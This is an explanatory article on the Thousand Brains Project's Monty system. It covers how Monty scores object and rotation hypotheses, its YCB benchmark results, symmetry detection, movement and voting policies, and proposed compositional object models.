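When Monty has to recognize an object, it doesn't know the name, the rotation or where on the object the sensor is. Each hypothesis combines a possible answer to all three with a running score:

hypothesis = (object, rotation R, location ℓ, evidence e)

Monty creates the hypotheses from the first message. It goes through every stored point of every known object and assumes that the sensor is at that point. The rotation then follows from the orientation of the patch. If the object has rotation R, the patch that Monty stored with one orientation should now appear with another:

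S(sensed) = R × S(stored)

Monty solves this for the rotation:

R = S(sensed) × S(stored)⁻¹

In two dimensions, this means subtracting angles. If an edge lies at 20 degrees in the object's reference frame and the sensor detects it at 110 degrees, the object has turned 90 degrees.

Because Monty calculates the rotation, it can propose one that wasn't in its training. A program that instead tried a fixed list of rotations, in steps of 45 degrees about each of three axes, would have to check 512 settings for every stored point, and its best guess could still be off by many degrees.

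One patch usually leaves two possible rotations. The line along which a mug's wall bends least runs up and down the mug, but it doesn't show which end is up. On a flat surface or a ball, no direction of bending stands out, so Monty tries several rotations around the surface normal. With 77 known objects and, say, 100 stored points on each, there would be at least 77 × 100 × 2 = 15,400 hypotheses.

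### Evidence from movement

When the sensor moves, Monty shifts each hypothesis by the same movement, but turns that movement according to the hypothesis's own rotation:

ℓ(new) = ℓ(old) + R⁻¹v

It then compares what the sensor finds with what the model holds near the new location, and updates the score:

e(new) = e(old) + pose match + feature match

The Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module*, a page of Monty's documentation, describes how each step changes the evidence for a hypothesis. If the model has no point near the new location, the hypothesis loses 1. Otherwise it gets a pose score from −1 to 1, based on the angle between the sensed and stored orientations, plus a feature score from 0 to 1. The total change per step is therefore between −1 and 2. If several stored points are close enough, Monty uses the one that matches best. It searches farther along the surface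 than away from it, since a point just off a flat wall is probably not part of the wall.

For example, Monty might have stored two flat red objects with two points each: a mug with a rim at (0, 0) and a handle at (4, 0), and a can with a rim at (0, 0) and a wall at (4, 0). Color is the only feature. The sensor starts on the rim of an unknown red object. In this example, the patch gives no usable direction, so Monty has to try several rotations, but only two matter here, no rotation and a counterclockwise turn of 90 degrees. Four stored points and two rotations make eight hypotheses, and each starts with an evidence of 1 because the color matches everywhere.

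The sensor now moves by (0, 4) and meets a red handle. If the object has turned by 90 degrees, undoing the turn changes the movement from (0, 4) to (4, 0). Sensing continues at (4, 0), where the mug's model has a handle and the can's model has a wall. If the object has not turned, the movement stays (0, 4) and leads to a place where neither model has a point. For the four hypotheses that started on the rim, the scores change as follows, with an assumed pose match of −0.5 between the handle and the can's wall:

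| Hypothesis | Evidence at start | New location | Stored there | Pose match | Color match | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, turned 90° | 1 | (4, 0) | Handle | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Can, turned 90° | 1 | (4, 0) | Wall | −0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| Mug, not turned | 1 | (0, 4) | Nothing | −1 in total | | 0 |
| Can, not turned | 1 | (0, 4) | Nothing | −1 in total | | 0 |

The other four hypotheses started at the mug's handle or the can's wall. They have moved to (8, 0) or (4, 4), where the models are also empty, so they end at 0 too.

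Monty stops when the best hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin:

best evidence − margin > evidence of every other hypothesis

In the software, the margin is a percentage of the best score, and Goria gives the default as 20 percent. In the example, the best score is 3, so the margin is 0.6 and a rival would need more than 2.4 to keep the search going. The can has only 1.5, so Monty stops and outputs a mug turned by 90 degrees. With a larger margin, it would take more steps and make fewer mistakes. If no hypothesis leads by the margin after a maximum number of steps, such as 500, Monty outputs the current leader. The accuracy figures below include these less confident answers.

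Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty's set of hypotheses to a particle filter, a standard method for locating a robot on a map. They credit two earlier robotics papers, from 2011 and 2014, with treating object recognition as the problem of finding one's place on the object. The 2014 system compared large images taken from points around an object, whereas Monty works from small patches. The 2014 paper also did not measure how well its system estimated the object's pose.

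### Why color can only add evidence

Leadholm and colleagues wanted Monty to recognize objects by shape, as people mostly do, so a poor match in orientation lowers the evidence for a hypothesis, but a poor match in color does not. Suppose the unknown object in the example is a blue mug and both models are red. No hypothesis gains evidence from color. The correct one starts at 0 and rises to 1 when the shape of the handle matches, while the hypothesis for the can falls to −0.5. Monty still recognizes the mug, but with a lower score than if the color had matched.

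However, the rule only partly protects a hypothesis from color, because Monty compares hypotheses with each other, so evidence for one counts against the others. Suppose Monty learned a red mug and a blue can, and then senses the blue mug. The mug again ends at 1. The can starts at 1 because its color matches, loses 0.5 for its shape and gains another 1 for its color, so it ends at 1.5 and takes the lead. More steps on the handle would correct this, but steps on parts where the two objects have the same shape would increase the can's lead. The Thousand Brains Project acknowledges the problem and describes its aim as only "halfway achieved". One idea is to store several possible colors for each point. Another is to separate an object's shape from its coloring, so that one mug shape could go with many designs.

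### The test with 77 household objects

The main test uses 77 objects from the YCB set, a standard robotics benchmark of household items such as mugs, cans, cutlery, boxes and fruit. Leadholm and colleagues placed three-dimensional models of the objects, one at a time, in Habitat, a simulator for AI research. Monty first learned each object in the 14 rotations. Then it had to name the object and work out its rotation while the sensor took a different path over the surface, meeting points Monty had not stored.

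The easiest condition used the training rotations and perfect measurements. For the noise condition, the researchers added random errors to the measurements, typically about 2 millimeters in each location and 2 degrees in the surface directions, with smaller errors in hue and curvature. For the new-rotation condition, they turned each object to 14 random orientations. The hardest condition combined noise with new rotations and also replaced every object's color readings with the same intense blue. Monty had not trained with any of these changes.

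| Condition | Objects named correctly | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Training rotations, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations, everything blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing would be right 1.3 percent of the time. The most impressive result is how little accuracy drops on new rotations after training on only 14 views per object. The drop is small because Monty works out the rotation from the first patch, so an unfamiliar orientation requires no extra learning. Some of the remaining errors may come from parts of the surface that the training views barely covered.

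The test with noise shows that Monty copes with blurred measurements of a surface, but it provides little evidence about path integration when the sense of movement itself is unreliable. Each movement is the difference between two reported locations, so when Monty adds the movements together, the errors in the intermediate locations cancel out. After a hundred steps, its estimate of the total movement is wrong only by the errors in the first and last readings. An animal or robot that had to estimate each movement separately would drift farther off with every step.

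Leadholm and colleagues take the blue condition as evidence that Monty relies on the overall shape of objects. That seems right, since even a person would find many of the objects hard to tell apart without their colors and labels. But accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than in the same test with normal colors, so color normally helps Monty considerably. The emphasis on shape is also partly a design choice, because the scoring rule gives color less influence than orientation.

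A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers let Monty explore ten objects and compared the evidence it had gathered for each possible answer. Objects that produced similar patterns of evidence fell into groups that a person would recognize as cutlery, boxes and cups. Cups without handles were closer to each other than to the mug, and a yellow cup was far from a mostly yellow box of sugar. Monty had no labels for these groups, though it had the true name and rotation of every object during training.

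Goria, working outside the project, moved the benchmarks to a different simulator, MuJoCo, and retrained Monty's models there. With the training rotations, Monty named the right object in 220 of 231 trials, or 95 percent, compared with 98.3 percent in the project's published benchmark. With random rotations and noise, it was right in 201 or 202 of 231 trials, about 87 percent, which is close to Leadholm and colleagues' 88.1 percent. The software had changed between the tests, so this is not an exact replication, but the results don't seem to depend on one simulator.

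Both sets of results come from simulation, with a single object in view and nothing behind it. The camera gives the true depth at every pixel unless the researchers add errors. Monty starts each trial with the sensor on the object and treats everything it senses during the trial as part of that object. In a kitchen, it would have to find the edges of a mug among other things on the table and deal with reflections, shadows and hands that cover part of the mug. These results don't show how much accuracy Monty would lose in those conditions.

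### Recognizing symmetry

Some objects never satisfy the stopping rule. However long the sensor explores a plain bowl, a turn of 10 degrees about the vertical axis fits the evidence as well as a turn of 50 degrees. Monty therefore keeps a list of the rotations that are still in contention:

candidate rotations = all R with evidence ≥ best evidence − margin

If this list hardly changes for more than five steps in a row, and all the candidates belong to the same object, Monty classifies the object as symmetric, ends the trial and outputs the whole list. Leadholm and colleagues call such rotations "sensorimotor symmetric", meaning that no exploration of the object can distinguish them.

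Monty gets credit for the candidate closest to the truth:

rotation error = smallest angle between the true rotation and any candidate

This is fair for a bowl, because nobody could tell its equivalent rotations apart, but it could also hide failures. If Monty declared symmetry too early, with a hundred rotations still on its list, one of them would probably be close to the truth by luck, and the error would look small.

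The researchers checked for this with all 77 objects, in five new rotations each and with noise. They turned copies of the learned model by each rotation that Monty had classified as symmetric, then measured how well the copies lined up using the Chamfer distance, the average distance from a point in one copy to the nearest point in the other. The copies nearly coincided, unlike copies turned at random, so false symmetry is unlikely to explain the low rotation errors. However, the check uses only the positions of the points, so it would not reveal whether Monty had failed to account for a printed label that distinguishes one side of a can from another.

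Whether an object counts as symmetric also depends on what the sensor can reach. If a mug's handle is on the far side, where the sensor cannot reach it, a range of rotations will fit the evidence, even though the mug is not symmetric.

Leadholm and colleagues expect symmetry to be useful for more than scoring. Rolling a pencil between the fingers does not change how it writes, but swapping its ends brings the eraser to the paper. If a learning module could describe all the equivalent rotations of the pencil with one value, other parts of the system would not need to learn each rotation separately. Monty finds symmetry in models it has built itself, whereas earlier deep-learning methods for symmetric objects required complete, correct models of the objects during training.

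### Deleting hypotheses and sampling new ones

In the version that Leadholm and colleagues tested, all the hypotheses come from the first patch. Monty may stop updating hypotheses that fall far behind, but it cannot replace them. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Less Dependency on First Observation*, any noise or obstruction in that first patch therefore affects the hypotheses for the rest of the trial. The sensor also cannot move to another object unless someone tells Monty to start again, because every hypothesis assumes that the sensor is still on the first object.

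The versions of Monty available in 2026 can change the set of hypotheses during a trial. The Thousand Brains Project's *Looking Inside Monty’s “Brain”* (2025), a recorded talk, demonstrates the process with animations, and Goria gives the rule. For each hypothesis, Monty calculates the slope of the evidence, which is its average change per step over the last few steps:

slope < deletion threshold → delete the hypothesis

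highest slope of all ≤ burst threshold → sample new hypotheses for several steps

The second line applies when even the best hypothesis has stopped gaining evidence. Monty then adds new hypotheses for every known object, based on what the sensor is currently detecting. Goria compares this burst to the way a column, in the theory, starts again after an input it did not predict.

A change shows up much sooner in the slope of a hypothesis's evidence than in the total. Suppose a mug hypothesis has collected 30 points of evidence when the sensor moves onto a can. The mug hypothesis now loses 1 point per step, and a new, correct hypothesis for the can gains 1.5 per step from zero. After *k* steps they have 30 − *k* and 1.5*k* points, so the can hypothesis needs 12 steps to catch up. The slope for the mug hypothesis turns negative within a few steps, and Monty can delete the hypothesis then.

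The Thousand Brains Project's *Dynamic Adjustment of Hypothesis Space Size* reports that a prototype of this method improved recognition of both objects and poses. It was also faster, because Monty had very few hypotheses to update at most steps. The page gives no figures. The accuracy results in the table above come from the older method, so they don't reflect this change.

The change also exposed a weakness in the evidence score, which can grow without limit. An old hypothesis has an advantage over a new one simply because it has had more time to collect points. A running average would keep all scores within fixed limits, but the Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Bounded Evidence Performance* explains that older observations would then fade. If the sensor touched a mug's handle early and then spent a long time on the wall, Monty would gradually lose the one observation that ruled out a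 can. The project suggests making the sensor return regularly to the most informative parts of an object, but describes the problem as open.

Monty also generates new hypotheses only from the current patch and the stored points, without using its best hypotheses so far. The Thousand Brains Project's *Sample Offspring Hypotheses* proposes adding candidates close to the best ones, as many particle filters do. Monty could then correct a rotation that is nearly right, which it cannot do well while each hypothesis keeps the rotation it started with.

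### The cost of recognition

Monty has to compare its input with every object it knows, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of objects. This is manageable with 77 objects, but a person can recognize many thousands, and at that scale Monty would need hundreds of times as much computation for the first patch it senses of each object. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge this limit and hope to reduce the computation by merging similar models and by building objects from shared parts, so that Monty would not need a separate model of the handle for each mug.

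Monty was already slow with the objects it had. In *Possibility of Faster Recognition with Monty*, a thread on the project's forum, skj9865 reported recognition times of 3 to 5 seconds for each YCB object. Handwritten digits took about 20 seconds and characters from many alphabets 30 to 40, which is surprisingly long for flat shapes. Clay replied that the settings might not suit those datasets, for example because Monty was storing far too many points for each character. She added that Monty is research code written in Python and that the team had done little to speed it up. Most of the time goes into finding the stored points nearest to each hypothesis's location. The team tried other search methods, but they were no faster.

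Some of this is an engineering problem. Monty can update each hypothesis independently, so a computer with many processors could work on them at the same time. Deleting stalled hypotheses also reduces the work, although each burst of new ones again covers every known object. Monty can also save time by needing fewer steps, which depends on where the sensor moves and whether several learning modules can share their results.

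## How movement and voting speed up recognition

One patch of a mug's wall could belong to many objects, so Monty usually has to move its sensor many times before one hypothesis leads by the required margin. It can recognize the object sooner if the sensor moves to more informative places, or if several sensors observe different places at once and their learning modules share the results. Leadholm and colleagues measured the effect of each method using the YCB objects.

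### Random walks and curved edges

The simplest way for Monty to explore an object is a random walk. The camera stays in one place and tilts at random, so the spot it observes wanders over the visible side of the object. Sensory input affects the route only when the depth changes suddenly, which probably means the camera is no longer pointing at the object. Monty then reverses its last movement. A random walk wastes steps revisiting places. It also never reaches the far side, so a mug whose handle points away from the camera looks the same as a cup without one.

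Monty can also move its sensor like a finger, although the sensor detects color as well. It stays close to the surface, turns to face it squarely and slides along it, so it can travel all the way around the object. Where the surface bends strongly, the sensor tends to follow the bend, for example along the rim or handle of a mug. In one run that Leadholm and colleagues show, it moved up and down the side of a mug and then along the bottom edges. They call this rule innate because programmers wrote it into Monty, and it uses only the current input, not the stored models. People seem to follow similar rules of thumb when they identify objects by touch.

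Monty named more objects correctly with the finger-like sensor than with the random walk. It also needed fewer steps and more often reached a confident decision within the 500-step limit. But the rule for choosing a direction wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. The finger-like sensor can reach every side of the object, and Leadholm and colleagues think the gain in accuracy probably came from features that were out of the fixed camera's view. The sensor also moves in the same way during learning and recognition, so it tends to return to parts that Monty's models cover well. A fairer test of edge-following would compare it with a finger that slides around the object at random.

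### Testing the two leading hypotheses

Once Monty has candidate objects, it can use its stored models to choose where to move the sensor next. Suppose the sensor has explored only the handle of a spoon, and the two leading candidates are a spoon and a fork. Exploring more of the handle will hardly help tell them apart. A person would check the other end, and Monty's "hypothesis-testing policy" sends the sensor there too.

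Monty begins by laying one model over the other. For each hypothesis, it subtracts the sensor's location ℓ from every stored point x and then applies the object's rotation R:

aligned point = R(x − ℓ)

Both models now have the sensor at the origin, and each has the orientation that its hypothesis gives it. Let a₁, a₂, … be the aligned points of the leading model and b₁, b₂, … those of its rival. For each point of the leading model, Monty finds the distance to the nearest point of the rival. It then chooses the point where this distance is largest:

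goal = the point aᵢ with the largest value of minⱼ |aᵢ − bⱼ|

Here is a simplified spoon and fork with five points each, in centimeters, after Monty has aligned them at the end of the handle:

| Point on the spoon | Nearest point on the fork | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| End of the handle (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Middle of the handle (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 |
| Neck (12, 0) | (12, 0) | 0 |
| Side of the bowl (16, 2.5) | (16, 1) | 1.5 |
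| Near the tip (19, 0.5) | (19, 1) | 0.5 |

The sensor therefore moves to the side of the bowl. If the object is a spoon, the spoon hypothesis can gain up to 2 points of evidence there. The fork's model has nothing to compare within a search radius of 1 centimeter, so the fork hypothesis loses 1 point. In Leadholm and colleagues' example with a real spoon model, the evidence shifted sharply as soon as the sensor made this move. The same procedure can distinguish two rotations of one object, such as a mug with its handle on the left or on the right.

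This policy needs no training of its own. As soon as Monty has a model of a new object, it can compare that model with the others, whereas a system that learned its movements from rewards would normally need practice first. Monty uses the policy only after a minimum number of steps and only when the leading hypothesis has enough evidence, because testing two poor candidates against each other would waste time.

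The formula considers only points on the leading model, so it can miss a feature that only the rival has. If the leader is a plain cup and the rival is a mug of the same size, every point on the cup has a close neighbor on the mug, so the formula doesn't direct the sensor to the handle, the only part that would distinguish them. The formula also compares locations and ignores color, so it can't find the label that distinguishes two boxes of the same shape. If the leading hypothesis is wrong, the goal may lie in empty space. A sensor that is off the object sends no message to its learning module, so a miss apparently would not count against the hypothesis that caused it.

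### A gain of three trials

When Leadholm and colleagues added hypothesis testing to the finger-like sensor, accuracy rose from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. They tested 77 objects with noise, each in five new rotations, for a total of 385 trials. The accuracy gain therefore amounts to three more correct answers, 371 instead of 368, which could easily be due to chance.

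Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is small. They attribute this to the edge-following sensor already doing well, which left little to improve, and they expect deliberate tests to matter more when objects are harder to tell apart. This is plausible, because most pairs of household objects differ in so many places that almost any route over the surface is enough to distinguish them. Showing it would require a set of objects with many very similar pairs, like the spoon and the fork.

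The simulation also makes the policy look more efficient than it would be in practice. The simulated sensor jumps straight to the coordinates of its goal, but a robot arm would have to travel there without hitting the object or the table, and it might first have to turn the object over. The step count leaves this out, because a jump across the whole object counts the same as a small shift. On a real arm, a policy that saves two steps could easily take longer. The sensor could also jump in the main recognition test, so the accuracy figures from that test don't come from a camera with a fixed viewpoint.

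The places that the policy tests most often could also be useful during learning. The Thousand Brains Project's *Model-Based Exploration Policy* proposes that Monty learn such places in more detail because they distinguish similar objects, as the heads of forks and spoons do. Monty would then have to decide for itself when to explore and when to test, but it can't yet switch flexibly between the two, according to the project's *Implement Switching Between Learning and Inference-Focused Policies*.

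### How learning modules vote

The Thousand Brains Project's *Multiple Learning Modules*, a tutorial, compares recognition with one small sensor to looking through a straw. A Monty system can have several sensors, each connected to a learning module with its own models of the objects. After every step, each module sends votes to the others, much as columns in the theory reach agreement through long-range connections. A vote from module A to module B works as follows:

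1. Monty calculates the displacement d from A's sensor to B's sensor.
2. For each of A's hypotheses, it works out where B's sensor must be on the object if that hypothesis is correct: ℓ(vote) = ℓ + R⁻¹d
3. It rescales the evidence for A's hypotheses so that the lowest score becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1.
4. A sends only the hypotheses whose rescaled evidence passes a threshold, such as 0.8.
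5. For each of B's hypotheses about the same object, Monty looks for votes that arrived close to its location and adds their value, multiplied by a fixed weight, to its evidence.

Step 2 uses Monty's formula for path integration, with the displacement between two sensors in place of a movement. A second sensor can therefore replace some movement. Rescaling prevents a module that has made many observations from outweighing one that has made few. The threshold saves a lot of computation, according to the Thousand Brains Project. With a threshold as high as 0.8, all the votes are positive, so they can raise the evidence for B's hypotheses but can't directly lower it.

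Because votes include locations, two modules have to agree on the object, and their locations on it have to fit the displacement between their sensors. Take the mug from the earlier example, with a point on its rim at (4, 0, 10) and the top of its handle at (4, 0, 7). Suppose Monty also has a model of a jug with a point on its rim at (4, 0, 10) and the top of its handle at (4, 0, 5). Sensor A is on the rim of an upright object, and sensor B is on the top of a handle 3 centimeters below it, so the displacement is (0, 0, −3). Each sensor's evidence alone fits the mug and the jug equally well, but only the mug matches the displacement.

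If the modules only named objects, A would vote for both the mug and the jug, and B would still have a tie. With locations, both of A's votes put B's sensor at

(4, 0, 10) + (0, 0, −3) = (4, 0, 7)

With a search radius of 1 centimeter and a weight of 1, B's scores change like this:

| B's hypothesis | B's location | Location in A's vote | Distance | Evidence before | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
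| Mug | (4, 0, 7) | (4, 0, 7) | 0 cm | 2 | 3 |
| Jug | (4, 0, 5) | (4, 0, 7) | 2 cm | 2 | 2 |

B now favors the mug, though neither sensor has moved. The vote also depends on the rotation in each hypothesis. If A also has a hypothesis that the mug is lying on its side with the handle pointing up, undoing this rotation turns the displacement into (−3, 0, 0). The vote then places B's sensor at (1, 0, 10), in the open mouth of the mug. B's model has no surface there, so the vote is unlikely to strengthen any of B's hypotheses.

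Monty recalculates the displacement at every step, so the sensors don't need a fixed arrangement. This is necessary even for camera patches that move together, because when one patch falls on a part of the surface that curves away, the point it observes is farther from the others than before.

In this last step, Monty originally averaged the votes near each hypothesis, giving closer votes more weight. In the version that Goria used in 2026, each hypothesis receives only the strongest of its three nearest votes. This version compares locations but not orientations, even though the votes include both. A hypothesis with the right location and the wrong orientation can therefore get as much support as the correct one, so voting is a better check on an object's identity than on its orientation.

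Modules can also share control of the sensor. Each one can use the hypothesis-testing policy to propose a goal, along with a confidence value. This value is the evidence for the module's leading hypothesis divided by the number of observations the module has received. The motor system carries out the proposal with the highest confidence.

### More modules, fewer steps

To measure the effect of voting, Leadholm and colleagues arranged the sensors in a grid of neighboring patches and varied the number of patches and modules. Monty stopped when two modules had reached a decision. The number of steps fell considerably as they added modules, while accuracy stayed about the same. The Thousand Brains Project reports that in its own benchmarks, five modules needed roughly a third as many steps as one module and made fewer mistakes.

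Part of the reduction in the grid experiment might have occurred without voting. If a system needs two modules to reach a decision, one with eight modules waits only for its two fastest, which will usually finish sooner than both modules in a two-module system. The five-module benchmarks are better evidence that voting speeds up recognition, because they require three modules to decide. Monty then has to wait for the third-fastest module, which would be no faster than a typical single module if the modules worked alone. Running the same modules with voting switched off would show how much of the gain in each case comes from voting.

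Requiring more modules to agree takes more steps but reduces errors. In the tutorial's example with a mug and a banana, all five modules identified the mug. For the banana, one module's leading hypothesis was correct but had not reached the required margin when three other modules ended the trial. That module had made only 8 observations, compared with 20 to 30 for the others, because its sensor had pointed above the banana for much of the time.

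Voting reduces the number of movements, but not necessarily the amount of computation. If one module needs 30 steps and five modules need 10 each, the five together perform 50 updates, two-thirds more than the single module. They also have to process the votes. The benefit is greatest when movement is slow or when the modules can run at the same time on separate processors.

Repeated voting could also make Monty too confident. Module A's evidence raises module B's score, and B may then pass that higher score back to A as a vote at the next step, so one misleading observation can count several times. Neighboring patches are likely to observe similar surfaces, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between distant sensors. Accuracy stayed level in the grid experiment, which suggests that this did little harm with the YCB objects. It could matter more if several sensors shared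 the same error, for example because of a reflection.

### Shared names, and votes between sight and touch

Columns don't all have to learn the same objects to vote together. In the Thousand Brains Project forum thread *Major Milestone Alert 🚨 Two new papers!*, a team member gives the example of one column that has learned a mug, a hat and a bowl, and another that has learned a ball, a mug and a pen. The two can still vote on whether they are both sensing a mug. A third column that has learned only a pen, a hat and a ball would never vote for a mug. The team member guesses that a single column might learn between 10 and 100 objects, so a brain that recognizes many thousands would depend on columns that learn different but overlapping sets of objects.

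The modules do need a common name for each object they share. In the experiments, the researchers supply these names during training. Without them, each module would assign its own label, and one module's "object 12" might be another's "object 40". The Thousand Brains Project's *Generalize Voting to Associative Connections* proposes that modules learn which of their labels tend to occur together, but lists this as future work. Voting also assumes that the modules learned an object at the same time and therefore share a reference frame for it. Otherwise Monty would have to convert locations from one module's frame to the other's. For now, voting depends on supervised training, which makes it less like the brain than the rest of the algorithm, because cortical columns aren't told when they are learning the same object.

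A vote contains an object, a pose and a score, but nothing about how the sensor obtained them, so a vision module could in principle vote with a touch module. Leadholm and colleagues did not demonstrate this, and Monty still seems to lack it. The Thousand Brains Project says that Monty supports several modules only with the eye-like sensor, because the software can't yet handle sensors that move independently. So the example Leadholm and colleagues use to explain voting, two fingers on different hands, is still a thought experiment. The Thousand Brains Project plans to add learned voting between vision and touch. In the forum post *Multi-modal voting ext of Monty*, a community member describes code that would give more weight to votes from more reliable sensors, but adds that the model still needs revision to include a robust motor system.

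### What Monty inherits from robotics

Monty updates its hypotheses much as a particle filter in robotics updates a robot's possible positions. One difference is that a standard particle filter treats its scores as probabilities, while Monty's evidence only ranks the hypotheses, so a hypothesis with twice as much evidence isn't necessarily twice as likely to be correct.

The idea of choosing the most informative movement is also older than Monty. Leadholm and colleagues compare their hypothesis-testing policy to a 2008 method for locating a vehicle on the ocean floor by sonar, and to Browatzki and colleagues' *Active in-hand object recognition on a humanoid robot* (2014). Both methods select actions whose readings should differ greatly depending on which remaining candidate is correct. The 2014 system is the closest precedent for Monty. It ran on a physical robot that turned objects in its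 hand, so it had to deal with the physical demands of movement, which Monty's simulated jumps avoid.

Monty differs because it applies the idea to complete three-dimensional models whose rotation is also uncertain, and because it lets several modules propose movements and vote. The 2014 system was a single unit with no way to add more sensors. Leadholm and colleagues describe their voting algorithm as novel, which seems fair for object recognition, though teams of robots have long combined their position estimates in a similar way, using the distance and direction between robots.

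## Parts, behaviors and moving objects

Learning modules vote to agree on one object. But a mug with a logo on it is two objects in the same place, so one module can recognize the logo while another recognizes the mug, and both are right. Treating each such combination as a new object would require Monty to learn a hundred models for ten mugs and ten logos. It would be more efficient to learn the twenty parts once and store how they fit together. The project calls an object made of other known objects in a particular arrangement a compositional object. The theory also has to cover objects that change, such as a stapler, and objects that move while the sensor explores them.

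### What the connections between regions might do

*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025; revised August 2026) proposes roles for the long-range connections that voting doesn't explain. In the conventional account, only the last regions in a chain represent whole objects, but some of the wiring doesn't fit a chain. The second visual region gets some input from the eyes directly through the thalamus, so it doesn't have to wait for the first. The first regions for sight, touch and hearing connect to each other in both directions, although none is above the others in the hierarchy. Hawkins and colleagues therefore call the neocortex a "heterarchy", meaning its regions form a hierarchy in some respects but also work in parallel.

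Their first proposal is that the thalamus corrects for rotation separately for each column, since each fingertip can turn independently of the others. When someone reads a line of text with their head tilted by 20 degrees, their eyes rotate back only slightly, so the letters reach the retina at an angle. Following the line then takes a diagonal eye movement relative to the head. To use its models of letters and words, a column needs both the features and the movements corrected. Monty makes this correction by applying R⁻¹, the inverse of the object's rotation.

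Relay cells, which pass signals from the senses to the neocortex, would do this. In the textbook view, a relay cell for vision passes on the signal of one cell in the retina. In the proposal, it receives several signals and passes on one at a time. A signal from layer 6b, the lowest part of the column, determines which. For example, if six retinal cells form a ring around a seventh and the eye turns by 60 degrees, the pattern of light moves one place around the ring. Each relay cell then switches to the neighboring input, and the neocortex receives the same pattern as before.

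Anatomists have found that several retinal cells can connect to one relay cell in mice. In 1999, Sauvan and Peterhans tilted monkeys during recordings and found cells in the first visual region whose response to an edge did not depend on the tilt. Both findings fit the proposal, but neither shows a relay cell switching between inputs, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that neurons don't normally do this. People also have trouble recognizing faces upside down, which is a little surprising if the thalamus turns everything upright first, though the brain might need extra time to work out which rotation to undo.

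### One object as part of another

The second proposal is that hierarchical connections record which objects are parts of which. Take two columns that receive input from the same point on the retina, one in a lower region and one in a higher region. While the eye looks at the logo on a mug, the lower column represents the logo and the higher column represents the mug. At each point where the eye rests, the columns store a link between the two objects:

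1. **Identity.** Layer 3 of the lower column sends a code for "logo" to layer 4 of the higher column, which stores it as a feature at the current location on the mug. The code contains nothing about the logo's shape.
2. **Location.** Layer 6a of the higher column sends the current location on the mug back to layer 6a of the lower column, which links it to the current location on the logo.
3. **Orientation.** The thalamus compares the logo's orientation with the mug's, and the higher column stores the difference.

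For example, if the logo is rotated 30 degrees relative to the eye and the mug is rotated 10 degrees, the logo is rotated 20 degrees relative to the mug. If someone turns the mug by another 40 degrees, the first two angles become 70 and 50, and the difference is still 20. The higher column can therefore use the same link whatever the mug's orientation. It also doesn't have to relearn the logo, because the lower column already has a model of it.

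It might seem simpler to store one location, one orientation and one size for the whole logo. Hawkins and colleagues considered this and rejected it because of logos that bend. Suppose a logo is 8 centimeters long. On the mug, its first half runs horizontally around the wall and its second half turns 90 degrees and runs straight up. The links could look like this, with locations on the wall given as the distance around it and the height:

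| Location on the logo | Location on the mug's wall | Orientation of the logo on the mug |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 5) | 0° |
| (3, 0) | (3, 5) | 0° |
| (5, 0) | (4, 6) | 90° |
| (7, 0) | (4, 8) | 90° |

If the columns had stored only the pose from the first row, they would predict the last point at (7, 5), where the wall is blank. Separate links also work for a flat logo wrapped around a curved mug, where the far end looks compressed and then disappears from view. However, the columns can't predict the bend until the eye has visited it. Until then, the lower column would presumably use its own model of the logo to predict that the logo continues in a straight line.

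Near the surface of the cortex, the connections back to the lower region also spread across many neighboring columns. These columns receive input from slightly different points, so the higher column can't predict their exact locations on the logo, but it can make all of them more likely to recognize a logo. The lower region sends no equivalent signal to the higher one, because a logo could just as well be on a hat.

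No object has a fixed level in this scheme. While someone looks at a dog, the higher column might represent the dog and the lower one its head. A moment later, the higher column represents the head and the lower one an eye. Two regions can therefore represent structures with many levels, but only if something directs attention to the right level at the right time. The paper doesn't explain how the brain does that.

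Other parts of the scheme are also unfinished. Hawkins and colleagues have no detailed account of how the thalamus would compare two orientations, and they offer only a "best guess" about relative size. The clearest test they propose is to record from two neighboring regions while an animal attends to part of a familiar object. The lower region should represent the part and the higher region the whole. They also predict that the narrow connections between layer 6 in one region and layer 6 in another exist only where the connected columns sense the same place.

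### Testing Monty on mugs with logos

The Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* describes a set of common objects, such as mugs and bowls, with logos on their surfaces. Monty first learns each part alone, much as children learn letters before words. This makes the task much easier, because a system that has only seen a logo on a mug has no obvious reason to treat the logo as a separate thing. The project expects Monty to discover such parts by itself only later. One planned case is a logo that bends 90 degrees halfway along.

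Scoring is harder than it was for single objects because a trial has no single right answer. When the sensor is on the logo, "logo" is a correct answer for the lower module and "mug with logo" for the higher one. Once the sensor moves a centimeter to the side, the lower module should answer "mug". If naming either the part or the whole counted as correct, a module could pass without learning how the two fit together. The Thousand Brains Project team discussed this problem in a recorded meeting, *Modeling and Evaluating Compositional Object Representations* (2025). A month later, in the project's *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* (2025), Niels Leadholm discussed instead using prediction error, the difference between what a module expects to sense and what it senses.

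Prediction error needs no labels, so it would also work when Monty finds parts that nobody has named. But a module with one large model of the whole mug, logo included, could predict every point perfectly, so the researchers would have to test Monty on new combinations to show that it benefits from parts. For instance, Monty could learn one logo on a mug and another on a bowl, and then be tested with the logos swapped. If it learned the new combinations from far fewer observations than a version without parts, that would be good evidence of a benefit.

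The project plans a later dataset that comes closer to this. It consists of plates and cutlery on a dinner table, set normally or lined up in a row, in a modern or medieval style. The project can therefore change only the arrangement, by moving the same cutlery into a row, or only the parts, by swapping modern pieces for medieval ones.

Handwriting is another test. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* reports that Monty does not generalize well on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Monty stores each letter as one rigid shape, but two people may write the same letter with different proportions. The project expects better results once a lower module learns the strokes and a higher one learns how they fit together. This is plausible because a letter's strokes vary less than their exact positions, but the higher module would still have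 to tolerate strokes that are somewhat out of place.

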